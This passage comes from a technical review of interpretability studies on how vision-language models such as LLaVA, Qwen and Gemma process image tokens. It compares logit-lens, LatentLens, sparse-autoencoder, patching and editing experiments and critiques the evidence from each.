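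Drift also depends on the length of the input vector. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens have longer vectors than text tokens in all nine models, often 10 to 100 times as long. These language models normalise a state before each layer processes it, so a longer state doesn't receive a larger update. Suppose the layers together add a vector of length 500 at right angles to the input. The final state then has a cosine similarity to the input of 0.89 if the input has length 1,000, but only 0.20 if it has length 100. The gap between image and text tokens may therefore reflect their lengths more than how much the layers compute at each position.

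Fan and colleagues tested this by shrinking the projector's output vectors to 1% of their length. The image tokens then changed from layer to layer much as text tokens do, and the model understood images less well. They conclude that the projector makes the vectors long so that they bypass the early layers. The experiment supports the idea that length keeps the states stable, but it is weaker evidence that the stability is useful, because the model had never trained on short image vectors and might have done worse for that reason alone.

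The length of image-token vectors may also help explain where the logit lens fails. The lens works well in the late layers of Krojer and colleagues' OLMo models, which have the shortest image-token vectors. The three models where it never works well, Llama-3 with SigLIP, Llama-3 with DINOv2, and Qwen2 with SigLIP, have much longer ones. LatentLens still finds fitting words for most image tokens in these three models.

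The layers may be unable to turn such long vectors towards the vocabulary rows, so the content passes through the model without becoming readable with the logit lens. This would fit the alignment account, which separates having the content from having it in the right direction. But length can't be the only cause, because DINOv2 produces the longest vectors with every language model, yet the logit lens improves in the late layers of Qwen2 with DINOv2.

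### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens can compare an image token with text states from any layer, so Krojer and colleagues also recorded which layer the best matches came from. An image token at layer 0 usually resembles text from about layers 8 to 16 rather than the first layers, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap.

With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the five nearest text states for an image token at layer 0 come from layer 8. Once the image tokens reach layer 8, they best match text from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the best matches come from layer 16 at every image-token depth. In the six publicly available models, early image tokens also best match text from a later layer, though in Qwen2-VL that is only layer 4.

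Krojer and colleagues attribute the leap to the encoder's earlier processing. At layer 0, the word "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, and the language model needs several layers to add the context. An image token enters the language model in a state that words reach only in later layers, because the encoder has already combined its patch with the surroundings. If the layers then change it little, it can keep the same nearest text layer across many layers.

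This also helps explain why words can be found at layer 0 even though logit-lens scores there are low. The logit lens can fail on text in the early layers too, so it may decode an image token that resembles text from layer 8 as poorly as it decodes that text, even if the token contains everything needed to name the object.

The exact layers are uncertain because Krojer and colleagues stored text states from only eight depths. "Layer 8" means that layer 8 did better than layers 4 and 16, so the best match might be at layer 6 or 11. Text states from some layers could also be closer to all image-token states for reasons unrelated to meaning. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence that a few unusually large coordinates dominate the similarities. Subtracting each layer's average text state before comparing would also rule out a shared direction spread over many coordinates.

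### When image tokens match features learned from text

Another way to compare image tokens with text uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with almost all of the weights aₖ equal to zero

Researchers fit a separate dictionary of these directions, called features, for each layer, usually on text. They describe each feature by the kind of text that activates it. If a dictionary learned from text also describes an image token well, the token resembles text at that layer.

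In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to CLIP and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They froze both models and trained only a single matrix between them, so the language model's existing dictionaries still applied. At each layer, they measured the squared error of the approximation and the share of features that were active. They also took the three most active features for each image, excluding very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

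All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the early layers and the encoder's output are misaligned.

This seems to contradict the LatentLens results, perhaps partly because the two methods compare different things. Each dictionary describes text from its own layer, while LatentLens can match an image token at layer 0 with text from layer 8. The layer 10 dictionary might therefore describe an image token's state at layer 2 better than the layer 2 dictionary does. Applying later dictionaries to earlier states would test this. The difference in methods probably isn't the whole explanation, because layer 18 is nearly 70% of the way through Gemma, whereas layers 8 to 16 are a quarter to half of the way through a 32-layer model.

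Vector length could account for some of the rest. If a dictionary misses 10% of a vector's length, the squared error is 1 for a vector of length 10 and 100 for a vector of length 100. Long vectors may also push more features above zero. Image tokens could then appear badly aligned until the text states have grown to a similar length. Dividing the error by the state's squared length would remove this effect from the first measure. Vector length is less likely to explain the match between descriptions and pictures, which depends only on which features are strongest.

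Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late convergence in two sizes of Gemma 2 but not in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the errors stayed high in every layer, the image tokens activated too many features, and few of the strongest features matched the picture at any layer.

They then added the dictionary's error to the training loss for the projector:

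L = L(answer words) + average over chosen layers of ‖SAE(h) − h‖²

Here SAE(h) is the dictionary's approximation of the image-token state h. With this extra term, from the first layer on, the error and the number of active features were close to those for text in all the language models tested. For the smaller Gemma with DINOv2, the share of layers and images with a matching feature roughly tripled. The smaller Gemma generally did slightly worse on standard tests of image understanding, while the Llama model improved on most of them.

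The late match is therefore not a fixed property of the language model. The same frozen layers can work with image tokens that resemble text from the start, that come to resemble it late, or, in Llama's case, that never do. This weakens any argument that the layers must convert image tokens into text features before the model can use them.

### What the projector learns, and when

Krojer and colleagues varied the training of one model, OLMo with CLIP, and measured how the LatentLens score changed from its baseline of 72.3%. They also counted how many of the top five words for each image token stayed the same.

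| Change to the training | Change in score (points) | Words in common, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Single matrix as projector | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Only the first sentence of each caption | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Top-or-bottom task | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Top-or-bottom task, language model trained too | −30.2 | 0.0 |

Changing the seed alone replaces half of the words, mostly with closely related ones. The overlap of 2.1 for a single matrix is therefore close to the highest we could expect, and a simpler projector gives much the same readings.

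Training the language model raises the score by 5.5 points, so adapting it to images may make image tokens somewhat more readable. But the gain is not much larger than the noise, since the score in a separate run with the original settings fell from 75.1% at step 6,000 to 71.3% at step 12,000. Either way, most of the readability is present without any change to the language model.

Answering "Where is the dog?" in the top-or-bottom task seems to require identifying which image tokens show the dog, yet LatentLens found only generic words for the image tokens. If the model did learn to find the objects, its image tokens must identify them in a form that doesn't resemble text states. The model could also have relied on typical positions, such as clouds being at the top. Either way, learning to produce captions seems to make image tokens resemble text about their content.

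The checkpoints from the separate run show when this resemblance develops at each depth.

| Training step | Score in layers 0–1 | Score in layers 2–31 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| 6,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| 12,000 | 71.0% | 71.4% |

At step 1,000, the image tokens are readable when they enter the language model, but most become unreadable after a couple of layers. By step 6,000, they stay readable all the way through. The language model was frozen throughout training, so the improvement in the deeper layers comes entirely from the projector's outputs. The language model's layers can make a readable input unreadable.

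The projector may be learning to produce longer vectors that the layers can't easily overwrite. This would fit Fan and colleagues' shrinking experiment, and measuring the vectors' lengths at each checkpoint would test it.

The language model still influences what the projector learns, because gradients pass through its layers during training. Its concepts could therefore affect the image tokens even if its layers add little to them afterwards. These measures of change between layers would not detect that influence.

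### An encoder trained without text

LatentLens finds fitting words for DINOv2's image tokens about as often as for CLIP's, although DINOv2 was trained without text. But an encoder trained only on images can lose some content. When a picture contains printed words, LatentLens recovers those words from CLIP's image tokens but returns generic words such as "screenshot" for DINOv2's. DINOv2's training presumably did little to teach it to distinguish printed words. The language model can't restore letters that the encoder has discarded, even though it can spell.

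DINOv2 does, however, give the language model better information about where objects are. For the strongest text features that matched an object in the picture, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the image token that most activated each feature was inside the object's bounding box. With the smaller Gemma and their extra training loss, the token was inside the box 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP. They attribute the gap to CLIP's training, which rewards matching the whole picture to its caption but does little to keep information about each object in the patches that show it. CLIP did better with larger language models, but DINOv2 remained well ahead.

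The encoder strongly affects both what information the image tokens contain and where that information is. If the language model's layers rebuilt the image tokens from its own concepts, we might expect the differences between encoders to shrink more than they do.

### Sending image tokens straight to the middle layers

If image tokens already resemble the middle-layer states of text tokens, they might not need the early layers. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the image tokens enter the language model at a later layer. The table gives these versions' average scores on groups of standard tests.

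| Entry layer | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding invented content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

The model's performance drops very little on any task when the image tokens skip the first few layers. Its average score rises slightly, almost entirely because it locates objects better, and Fan and colleagues suggest that the early layers disturb spatial information.

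Scores start to fall when the image tokens enter at layer 8 or 10. This may be because the image tokens miss processing in layers 6 to 9, but a late entry also leaves the text positions fewer layers in which to attend to the image. Fan and colleagues trained each version, so the projector and the language model could adapt to the new entry point. The results therefore show that a model can be trained to do without early processing of image tokens, but not that the early layers do nothing in the original model.

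Another measurement by Fan and colleagues suggests that these layers do change the image tokens. They counted how many image tokens inside an object's box had the object's name among their five nearest input embeddings. In the original LLaVA-1.5, the share rises from about 2% at the input to about 10% after layer 7. In the late-entry versions, the share starts at nearly the same level whichever layer the tokens enter, then rises more gradually over the following layers. The layers after the entry point make the tokens more word-like, and the projector doesn't compensate for the skipped layers by doing so beforehand. This looks like alignment happening inside the language model.

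Fan and colleagues also trained versions without the attention updates at image positions, and others without the feed-forward updates there. Scores on general questions fell by less than one point in both cases. The score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 with one change and to 50.6 with the other, but the paper's summary table and detailed table are inconsistent about which change produced which score. Fan and colleagues write that removing attention does more damage, so locating objects probably depends more on mixing information between patches than on the feed-forward updates.

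For general questions, neither kind of update at the image positions seems to matter much. This fits poorly with a strong version of the reshaping account, in which the model depends on concepts that its layers add to image tokens. The model could still add stored knowledge at the answer positions, after attention has copied the visual information there.

### Cutting the vision encoder short

*Reading Images Like Texts* studies the same problem by varying the encoder's depth. It removes every encoder layer after a chosen one, passes the shortened encoder's output through the rest of LLaVA-1.5, and applies the logit lens at layer 25 of the language model. The language model stays the same, so any change in the words the lens produces comes from the encoder's depth.

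With only the first few encoder layers, the lens returned mostly punctuation and blanks. On 50 photographs, words for attributes such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from encoder layer 5 and peaked at around layer 15. Object names such as "bear" then replaced them. If the language model could easily recognise a bear from its fur and colour, it should have produced "bear" from the shallower encoder's output too. The results suggest that the deeper encoder layers do much of the recognition.

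The study also used the decoded words to answer whether an object was in the picture, with "yes" if any patch decoded to the object's name. Accuracy stayed at about 50% or below until around layer 12 of the vision encoder and then rose. Because these layers are in the vision encoder, the result doesn't show the language model gradually recognising objects. If the lens never returns the object's name, this method always answers "no", which is correct half the time when half of the objects are absent. The paper's comparison of the early scores to random guessing is therefore misleading.

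The main weakness is that the study used a projector trained on the output of a nearly complete encoder. It acknowledges that training a new projector for each depth would have been more rigorous. It argues that the final encoder state is a sum that includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so the projector should have learned to handle those too. But the projector was trained only on the earlier outputs combined with the later ones. Without the later ones, the input vectors may differ in direction and length from those in training, which could explain some of the missing object names.

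Takishita and colleagues also found that a language model could recover the names of animal parts after they blocked attention in CLIP. The language model can therefore do some of the recognition when the encoder has done less than usual, though this seems less necessary in normal use.

### Putting the question before the image

The changes described so far come from the model's weights and the image. A question placed before the image can also change the image-token states.

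At layer 18 of a vision-language model, *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compared the image-token states in each arrangement with those for the image shown alone.

| Arrangement | Average cosine similarity to the image alone |
|---|---|
| Question after the image | 0.91 |
| Question before the image | 0.86, with a minimum of 0.62 |

The states of image tokens at some positions changed much more than the average. When the question appeared both before and after the image, the states were identical to those with the question only before it, as expected, because the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to text that comes after them.

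A question after the image can't change the image tokens either, so something else must have differed between the runs to produce the 0.91, perhaps a system message or other text before the image. The question's own effect is therefore smaller than the full drop from 1 to 0.86. Comparing the two arrangements directly, or two different questions before the same image, would isolate this effect better.

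A low similarity also doesn't show what changed. Song, Lepori and Pavlick found a more specific effect, that image tokens mark which objects an earlier instruction is about. Together, the two studies are good evidence that putting the question first changes the image tokens, and that part of the change is relevant to the task.

Putting the question before the image changes the image tokens' states but doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, the model did worse with the question first, which the paper attributes to the many image tokens separating the question from the answer. Repeating the question after the image is meant to keep the changed states while also putting the question close to the answer.

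Text can also influence how a model interprets a picture without changing the image tokens much. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) studied pictures that people can see in two ways, and gave models a hint such as the first letter of one interpretation. Information about the hint moved to the final position mainly over layers 15 to 20, while the contribution of attention to the image changed relatively little. The researchers had expected the hint to change what the text positions attended to in the image. A change in the model's answer after a hint is therefore poor evidence that the hint changed what the image tokens represent.

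In PaliGemma, the prompt can influence the image tokens even when the image comes first. According to *PaliGemma* (2024), this is meant to let image tokens "lookahead" at the task and update their representation. No study seems to have measured how much their states change with the prompt. Shanbhag and colleagues found a small amount of attention from image to text positions, which shows that the route is in use, but a small attention weight can still carry a large update, or one that makes no difference. A simple way to measure the change would be to run the same photograph with "What colour is the dog?" and "How many dogs are there?", compare the states patch by patch at each layer, and then test whether a probe can tell from the image tokens alone which question the model received.

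## Interventions that test whether the model uses what the lens reads

A lens can decode a word from an image token even if no later computation depends on the part of the state that produced the word. Suppose the image token for a patch showing a dog has the state (1, 1). The unembedding row for "dog" is (1, 0), so the lens reads only the first coordinate, but the attention heads that carry information to the answer read only the second. Setting the first coordinate to zero would remove "dog" from the lens reading without changing the answer. The answer would change if the second coordinate were set to zero instead, but the lens reading would stay the same.

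When the lens decodes a word from an image token's last-layer state, that state can't affect the answer, because no later computation uses it. To test whether earlier states do, researchers have to change them during a run and see whether the answer changes. Removing information from a state tests whether the model relies on it. Adding information gives weaker evidence about normal use, because it tests only whether the model can respond to it. Chameleon, for example, responded to added colour-word vectors, though its own image tokens rarely resembled them.

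### Replacing the tokens that show an object

Neo and colleagues replaced some of the projector's output vectors with a single average vector computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Because the average has a typical length, it disturbs the model less than a vector of zeros would.

They chose small objects, covering about 13 image tokens on average. They kept only photographs in which the model named the object in the original image but not when noise covered its pixels, because models can often guess a hidden object from the rest of the scene. The model then had to describe the picture, say whether the object was present, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications became wrong.

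| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The model still identifies most objects when their own tokens are replaced, so the adjacent tokens must also carry information about the object, as we would expect from an encoder that mixes patches. The unusually long vectors, which earlier work linked to information about the whole image, matter very little here.

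Neo and colleagues collected 4,318 photographs, but the LLaVA-1.5 figures probably come from a small sample. Apart from the random baseline, every percentage for descriptions and yes-or-no answers is a multiple of 1/39, so 51% would be 20 photographs out of 39. With so few photographs, the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The gap between object tokens and random tokens is still far too large to be chance. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens in another model, LLaVA-Phi, caused even larger drops of 83%, 86% and 96%.

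This experiment shows where the information is, but it doesn't test the direction that the lens decodes. It replaces all 4,096 numbers of each vector at layer 0, where the logit lens finds essentially no object names in LLaVA-1.5. Both accounts predict the drop. On the alignment account, the tokens bring in the object's identity, and on the reshaping account, the layers still need visual information to work on.

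The number words in the photograph of apples were still there after Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens, so the unchanged description doesn't show that the model ignores those words.

### Blocking attention to the object

Neo and colleagues also left the image tokens unchanged and stopped the last position, where the model predicts the answer, from attending to some of them. They did this in one range of layers at a time. The table gives the remaining performance on the open questions, with 1.00 meaning no effect.

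| Layers with blocked attention | Object and adjacent tokens blocked | Rest of the image blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Information from the object seems to reach the last position mainly in layers 15 to 24. In the same model, the number of object names readable with the logit lens peaked at layer 25.7 on average. Much of the transfer may therefore happen before the names are most readable. This is tentative, because the ranges overlap and the difference between 0.82 and 0.89 is about seven questions in a hundred.

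Two thirds of the performance remained even with attention to the object blocked in every layer, so information about the object must also reach the answer through other positions. The question's tokens are an obvious candidate, because they can attend to the image and the last position can attend to them. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found two coexisting routes in LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, and which one dominates depends on the task and the data. The figure of 0.82 therefore understates how much the model depends on the object's tokens. Neo and colleagues ruled out one indirect route, a summary in the last row of image tokens, because blocking attention to that row had no effect.

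*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gives further evidence that the image positions matter. It copied hidden states between runs of nine models, using cases where the picture and the text conflict, and counted how often the answer flipped. Copying only the states at text positions flipped 0–2% of answers, while copying only those at image positions kept 97–101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, and 70% in Qwen2-VL. These experiments also move whole states, so they can't show whether the model used the components that a lens decodes as words.

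### Removing a word's direction

Editing a single direction is a closer test. In a method called ProjectAway, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, tried to make models stop mentioning an object by removing its word from the image tokens. They first gave the language model the object's name as text and recorded the hidden state t of the name's last token at a chosen layer. They then edited every image token k at another chosen layer:

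k′ = k − α (k · t / ‖t‖²) t, if k · t is positive

If k · t is zero or negative, the edit leaves the token unchanged. With α = 1, the edit removes exactly the part of k that points along t. Suppose a patch showing a dog on grass has the state k = (2, 1) and t is (1, 0). The edited state is (0, 1), and the logit lens now returns "grass".

For LLaVA-1.5, however, Jiang and colleagues used α = 3.5, which turns (2, 1) into (−5, 1). This pushes the state strongly away from "dog", so a changed caption doesn't show that just removing the word would have been enough. At higher values of α, captions became nonsensical.

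They applied the edit to objects that the models had mentioned in captions of 5,000 COCO photographs, one object at a time. The table shows how often the object disappeared from the caption.

| Model | Layer edited | α | Hallucinated objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 1 | 1.5 | 83.3% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19 | 3.5 | 86.0% | 6.9% |

Jiang and colleagues also tested the edit without being told which objects were hallucinated. They used it to remove every object whose highest logit-lens probability in the image fell below a threshold. On 500 photographs, this reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP (25.7%) and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA (23.8%). These figures compare beam search with and without the edit. Greedy generation without the edit produced fewer hallucinations than beam search without it, so the improvement over greedy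 generation is smaller, at 18% for InstructBLIP and 17% for LLaVA.

The edit has a strong effect on hallucinations but a weak effect on real objects, which suggests that the models don't identify a real object mainly through the direction of its word. If they did, pushing the image tokens away from the direction of "dog" should usually have removed a real dog from the caption. In LLaVA, the edit at layer 19 may come too late, because the text positions have already received information from the image for 18 layers. But this can't explain the InstructBLIP result, where the edit comes at layer 1 and 84% of real objects remain in the caption. The models probably represent a visible object in several directions, and one text state captures only some of them.

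The settings may exaggerate the contrast between hallucinated and real objects, though. Jiang and colleagues tuned the layers and α to remove hallucinations without losing real objects, so other settings might remove more real ones. Hallucinated objects may also be easier to remove because the model was only just likely enough to mention them. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the particular word.

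The reshaping account could explain some hallucinations. A language model that associates picnic tables with chairs could add "chair" to the image tokens and then mention a chair that isn't there. The edit's success suggests that something related to the hallucinated word is present at the image positions and affects the caption. But in InstructBLIP the edit worked best at layer 1, before the language model had much opportunity to add anything, so the misleading content more likely came in with the image tokens. In LLaVA, the best layer was in the middle of the model, so the content could have come in with the image tokens or been added by the language model.

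### Replacing one concept with another

Feucht and colleagues went further and replaced one object with another inside Qwen3-VL models. Their edit uses the verbalization lens's matrix L, which maps an image-token state to a vector that the vocabulary can read. To edit the state itself, they needed to go the other way, from the unembedding row u for a word to a direction v in the image-token states:

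v = L⁺u

L⁺ is an approximate inverse of L. An exact inverse would be unstable, because L shrinks some directions almost to nothing. If L multiplied one direction by 0.001, the inverse would multiply that direction, and any noise in it, by 1,000. Feucht and colleagues therefore kept only the strongest directions, enough to account for 60% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). The resulting low-rank inverse changes fewer directions in the state.

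They then edited the state a at every image position and in every layer:

λ = (a · v_old) / ‖v_old‖²

a′ = a − λv_old + αλv_new

Here λ measures how much of the old concept the state contains. The edit removes that amount and adds α times as much of the new concept. At a patch that doesn't contain the old concept, λ is close to zero and the edit changes almost nothing, so nobody has to mark where the object is.

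The toy model shows why the inverse matters. A dog patch has the state (0, 1), a cat patch has (0, −1), and the head copies the second coordinate to the first. The unembedding row for "dog" is (1, 0). If we use that row directly as v_old, λ is 0 and the edit does nothing. The inverse gives (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, −1) for "cat". With α = 1, the edit turns (0, 1) into (0, −1), and the head then copies the "cat" value, −1, to the first coordinate.

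Feucht and colleagues tested the edit on 256 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen new object, and used the AI model o4-mini to score the captions. Directions from the inverse worked better than the raw unembedding rows. After an edit from "ant" to "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with the ant's reddish-brown colour resting on a green plant stem. After an edit from "tractor" to "revolver", the larger Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a classic car, apparently because the wheels and driver were still in the picture.

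These captions are good evidence that the model uses the edited directions for more than reading text. They also suggest that the model represents an object's identity partly separately from its colour and parts, since the identity can change while the colour and parts stay the same.

The edit worked best with α above 1, and the published examples use 4 or 5. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the new concept has to override traces of the old one that v_old doesn't capture, which agrees with how well real objects survived ProjectAway. But the successful edits add more of the new concept than the state contained of the old one, so they show that the model can follow an amplified signal, not that it normally depends on one of ordinary strength. Setting α to 0 would be a better test of normal use, because it would remove the old concept without adding anything.

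The plain logit lens compares an image token with each word's raw unembedding row, but that row is less effective for changing the model's behaviour than the direction the heads read. An image token can therefore influence the answer without first aligning with its word's row. The alignment account may still correctly describe how the layers change image tokens, but the model may not need that change to produce the answer.

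The edit doesn't show where the original concept came from, because it applies to all layers at once. Editing only layer 0 would be more informative. If "ant" then returned in later layers, the language model would be rebuilding the concept from the remaining features, as the reshaping account predicts. If the model described an iPod instead, a concept present in the input would be enough to produce the description.

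### Moving image-token states between layers

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) copied image-token states from late layers into early layers in three models and measured the effect on five tasks. Each task had an image version and a text version. For example, the models counted the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. They were usually more accurate on the text versions.

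For each image, the researchers ran the model once and recorded the image-token states from one, three or five neighbouring layers in its second half. They then ran it again with those states inserted into layers in its first half. The copied states went through the middle layers a second time, and the question and answer positions could attend to them from the earlier layers onward.

Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains differed a lot between tasks.

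| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | +4.2 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| Finding an object's colour from its position | +0.6 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Recalling a fact about a person or landmark | +0.3 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Judging the sentiment of a scene | +2.1 | +17.8 | +5.5 |

The fifth task was arithmetic with printed numbers. If the average of 4.6 gives every model and task equal weight, the models must have gained about 8 points on average in arithmetic.

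Factual recall gained only 1.5 points on average, the least of any task, although on the reshaping account the gains should be largest where the answer needs stored knowledge, such as the country of a landmark. Arithmetic gained much more, and there the model mainly needs the printed digits in a form that its text-trained weights can process. This favours the alignment account. Judging sentiment could involve associations from text, such as balloons with happiness, but most of its average gain comes from Pixtral alone.

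The language model may still add stored knowledge at other positions. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that identifying a person or landmark may require more processing at the question's tokens.

Part of the gain may come from chance, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. In a model with 28 layers, their ranges allow 195 pairs of source and target layers, with up to three window sizes for each. Unless they chose the pair on separate prompts, chance would make the best of these several hundred settings look better than it is. They partly controlled for this by applying a similar procedure to the text versions, where the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on text was already higher, so it had less room to improve.

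Nikankin and colleagues attribute the gains to timing. They found that the image tokens became highly similar to the hidden states of a matching text only in late layers, after most of the information had moved to later positions. This agrees with Neo and colleagues' attention-blocking results. The late states that are easiest to read as words may therefore contribute little to the answer in an ordinary run, even though the model could use them if they appeared in earlier layers.

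Shanbhag and colleagues copied states in the opposite direction, from layers 2–4 of Qwen2-VL-2B into layers 25–27. Copying image-token states this way barely changed the output, with a KL divergence of about 0.01, while copying text-token states gave a divergence of 11.36. They conclude that image tokens are already fully processed after the projector and can bypass the intermediate layers.

That conclusion is too strong, because by layer 25 of 28 the later positions may already have received the image information needed for the output. Almost any reasonable image-token states could then go into the last layers without changing the output. The result shows that the final changes at image positions hardly matter, which is also a reason for caution about late lens readings, but it provides little evidence about changes in the middle layers.

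In other tests, Shanbhag and colleagues found that copying early or middle states improved performance, raising a logit by about 3.5 and reducing the loss from 12.26 to about 10. If this is the usual loss in natural logarithms, the model gave the target a probability of about 1 in 200,000 before the change and at best 1 in 17,000 after it. Improving such an unlikely prediction is poor evidence about how the model answers questions correctly.

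*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) examines the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT. It replaced the outputs of projection matrices at image positions with average values. These matrices are inside the language model's layers and are separate from the projector. Accuracy often fell only slightly when the replacements covered a stretch of early or late layers, but fell much more when they extended into the middle layers. The models therefore need some of the middle-layer computation involving image tokens to maintain their accuracy.

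This result alone doesn't support the claim that the layers reshape the image tokens. If the replaced outputs include the keys and values that carry image information to other positions, replacing them would keep that information from the question and answer tokens even if the layers added nothing to the image tokens. Replacing only the updates to the image tokens, and leaving the keys and values intact, would distinguish between these explanations.

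### Errors on content that the model has encoded

A model can also give a wrong answer when its image tokens contain the right one. Veikherman and colleagues tried to estimate how often this happens in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. They asked about the colour, material or shape of an object and listed the possible answers. If the model called a red traffic light green, for example, they checked whether a probe could still find the traffic light and the colour red. The attribute part of the probe uses the logit-lens rankings of the correct value and its alternatives across layers.

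The probe found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These shares would be exact only if the probe were perfect, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound on μ, the true share of errors where the model has encoded the evidence. Let m be the share of errors where the probe finds no evidence. They added noise to the object's pixels, enough to weaken the evidence but not to hide the correct answer, and measured m₋, the share where the probe found none in the noisy pictures.

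Their key assumption is that, when the evidence is truly missing from the original image tokens, the probe fails to find it at least as often as it does in the noisy pictures. The errors without evidence then contribute at least (1 − μ)m₋ to the probe's failures:

m ≥ (1 − μ)m₋, and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m/m₋

For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the reported lower bound is 77.5%, which implies that m₋ is about 69%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%. An upper bound comes from pictures with a blurred background that makes the object stand out. For LLaVA, blurring barely raised the probe's detection rate, so this bound is less informative.

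The assumption could fail when the probe relies on associations. For a banana's image token, the probe might rank "yellow" above other colours because the language model associates bananas with yellow, even if the token contains no information about this banana's colour. Noise may not reproduce this mistake, because it can hide the banana as well as its colour. Testing only objects with unusual colours, such as blue bananas, would help.

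The conclusion that unused evidence explains at least half of the errors is fairly robust for LLaVA and less so for Qwen. To overturn it, the probe's false positive rate would have to be above 69% for LLaVA or 40% for Qwen.

Veikherman and colleagues then tried to make the models use the evidence. In every layer, they multiplied the attention weight from the question's tokens to the object by about 7.4 before the weights were rescaled to sum to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. It also made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with evidence supports their interpretation, but about three quarters of those errors remained. In some of those cases, the evidence may be in a form that a trained probe can extract but the model's attention heads can't.

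These errors are direct evidence that a correct lens reading doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but they don't strongly favour either account. Colour, material and shape need little background knowledge, so the alignment account can explain why the image tokens contain them. The failure seems to occur later, when other positions read those tokens. The reshaping account would gain support if the probe found evidence that only the language model's knowledge could supply, and removing that evidence changed the answer.

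## Lens readings scored against labelled images

If the words a lens produces at image positions are correct, they should match the labels people gave the same photographs. Researchers test this by using the readings to detect whether an object is present, outline where it is, and catch model answers that the picture doesn't support.

### Scores for whether an object is present

The usual score is the highest probability that the logit lens gives an object's word at any image position in any layer. Jiang and colleagues call it internal confidence:

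c(o) = max over positions i and layers l of p(o | h(i, l))

Here p(o | h(i, l)) is the lens probability of the word for object o. If "dog" has a probability of 0.72 at one patch in layer 20 and less than 0.01 everywhere else, its score is 0.72. When the tokenizer splits a name into several tokens, Jiang and colleagues use the highest probability among them, so a lamp could raise the score of "traffic light" through the token "light".

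On COCO photographs, objects in the picture generally had higher scores than absent ones. This is an easy test, because most of COCO's 80 categories are unrelated to any given photograph. A harder test uses only objects that the model mentioned in its caption, some of them hallucinated. For these, Jiang and colleagues compared internal confidence with the probability the model assigned to the object's word when it wrote the caption.

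| Model | Output probability, mAP | Output probability, AUC | Internal confidence, mAP | Internal confidence, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Average precision is calculated by ranking the objects by score, taking the precision at the rank of each object that is really in the image, and averaging those values. If two objects are really in the image and they rank first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these averages.

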